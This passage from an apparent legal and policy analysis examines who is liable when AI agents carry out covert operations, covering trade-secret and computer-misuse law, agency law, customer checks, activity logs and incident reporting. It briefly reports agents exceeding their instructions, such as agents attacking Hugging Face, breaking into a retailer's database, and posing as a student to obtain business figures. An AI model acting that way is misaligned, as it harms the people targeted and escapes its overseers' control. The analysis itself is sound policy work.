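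The act also leaves out most campaigns that urge the public to write to officials, and it doesn't cover regional regulators such as the Southern California air board. The UK's statutory register is narrower still, covering only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients.

### Theft and intrusion

Trade-secret and computer-crime laws don't require registration, but they can make the person directing an agent directly liable. American trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and EU law covers conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. The agent that posed as a student to learn Polish shop owners' margins might therefore have exposed the manager to a lawsuit. The shop owners would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to keep the figures secret, which would be difficult because they emailed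 them to a stranger.

Using agents is no defence to hacking either. The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised, which fits someone who directs agents to break into a server. US law similarly treats someone who wilfully causes a crime as if they had committed it in person. Even a broad goal may be enough. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who told agents to retrieve data from a list of companies can hardly claim that they expected the agents to get permission first.

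Intent is much harder to prove if nobody wanted the intrusion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although their instructions ruled out other methods, so a prosecutor would struggle to find a person with the required state of mind. The victim of such an attack would more likely have to bring a civil claim arguing that someone was careless.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, but people and companies can still be liable for what their agents do. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, but it lost because the chatbot was part of its own service. They also cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American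 states have adopted. The Act recognises that automated processes can form agreements, so a director can't escape a contract simply because an agent made it.

Liability is harder to assign when the agent does something the director never asked for. Kolt uses the common law of agency as a guide, but it doesn't apply directly because only a person or organisation can legally be an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of that law, makes a principal liable for wrongs that fall within the agent's actual authority or that the principal ratifies. The principal is also liable for harm caused by negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent.

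Suppose the furniture manager asks for a survey of retailers' prices, and an agent breaks into a retailer's database without the manager's authorisation. If the manager reads in the summary where the prices came from and uses them anyway, that could count as ratifying the break-in. If the manager instead deletes the prices and tells the retailer, liability would turn on whether the manager supervised the agent carelessly. That would depend partly on whether the agent had hacking tools it didn't need and whether the manager had ignored earlier warnings.

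The Restatement limits this kind of liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits such unpredictable agents, because a director could avoid liability for the accidents that autonomy makes likely. The problem may shrink as incidents accumulate. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it is harder to argue that nobody could have expected agents to break into a system outside their task.

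Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver on a worse problem. If liability depends on how much control a principal exercises, people could avoid it by failing to control their agents. Covert directors would benefit most, since they already want to leave as few traceable instructions as possible. The rule on careless supervision partly addresses this, because principals can be blamed for giving an agent broad access and then ignoring it.

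In theory, secrecy doesn't help the director much. A customer can usually rely on *apparent authority*. If a company makes it look as if someone may sign contracts, the company is bound even if it privately forbade this. A hidden director has created no such appearance, so this rule doesn't apply. But the Restatement largely makes up for this by preventing an undisclosed principal from relying on secret limits to an agent's authority. If a hidden owner's sales agent accepts an ordinary order, the owner can't later cancel it by citing an instruction the customer never saw.

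### When several contractors stand between

The mining company's managers asked only for a "digital campaign". They would still be responsible for the fake newsrooms if the agency reasonably understood the request to include them. A similar previous campaign, or a proposal that described the newsrooms, would be strong evidence that it did. If the managers knew nothing about the newsrooms, a claimant could argue that they were careless in choosing the agency. That claim would be weaker, because companies are generally less likely to be liable for independent contractors than for employees.

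The Restatement makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. This works when an agency hires a freelancer, because the client can recover its losses from the agency. An AI orchestrator has no money and no legal standing, so its responsibility has to pass to a person or company. Kolt calls the problem of deciding which of an agent's designers, sellers and users should be responsible the "many hands" problem. He suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

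In a covert operation, these two tests can point to different people. The director knew the plan and could have stopped it, but the provider is easier for a victim to find and has the money to pay damages. If courts tended to hold the provider liable, it would have a strong reason to check its customers, but honest customers would face higher prices or refusals because of those who hide what they are doing. If courts tended to hold the director liable instead, many victims would have nobody to sue. Delegation credentials would help as evidence, since a signed permission shows what the director authorised, but directors who want to stay hidden have the least reason to sign one.

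### Checking customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and AI providers could do the same before selling access to powerful agents. Such checks would have hindered the Iranian operators who signed up with foreign phone numbers and the Bangladeshi operator with 29 accounts. They would not have prevented the use of stolen keys in GTG-50029. The French agency was a real company and could presumably have passed the checks.

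The burden of identity checks would fall mainly on people who aren't hiding anything, or who are hiding from someone dangerous. A professional operator can pay a verified customer for access or run an open model, while a dissident who can't safely show identity papers may lose access. A more limited check would ask large business customers to declare who they are acting for, as banks ask companies about their real owners. Agencies could lie, but a false declaration would be useful evidence against them later.

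### Keeping logs

Kolt describes a proposal to give agents identifiers, log their activities and monitor them in real time. Logs would be especially valuable for long chains. Otsuka and colleagues note that records of tool use are often scattered across different programs, with nothing to connect a user's request to the actions it caused.

A log detailed enough to reveal a conspiracy could also reveal a law firm's cases or a journalist's sources. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity records could help attackers find valuable targets. Providers could reduce this risk by deleting the content of an agent's work sooner than the chain of permissions behind it. Investigators would then have less evidence of what the agent was for, but could still establish who had authorised it and when. Agents that run on the director's own computers would leave no log with anyone else.

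### Reporting incidents

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. EU law requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a 15-day reporting requirement for the whole United States in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

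Few covert operations would qualify under Anthropic's proposal, whose definition covers stolen or maliciously altered models, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A severe cyberattack might qualify, but seventy fake newsrooms, ghostwritten testimony or the impersonation of an activist would not. The public would still depend on what providers choose to publish about them.

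A broader duty to report would raise the question of who should receive the reports. Anthropic wants them exempt from public records laws, which would protect sensitive details but also keep the reports from journalists and victims. If the duty covered political influence, companies would be giving governments files on campaigns run by their critics as well as by their enemies. In some countries, the authority receiving the report might also be the one directing the agents. For example, a provider that reported the Malian surveillance platform to the Malian state would have been reporting it to the platform's customer.
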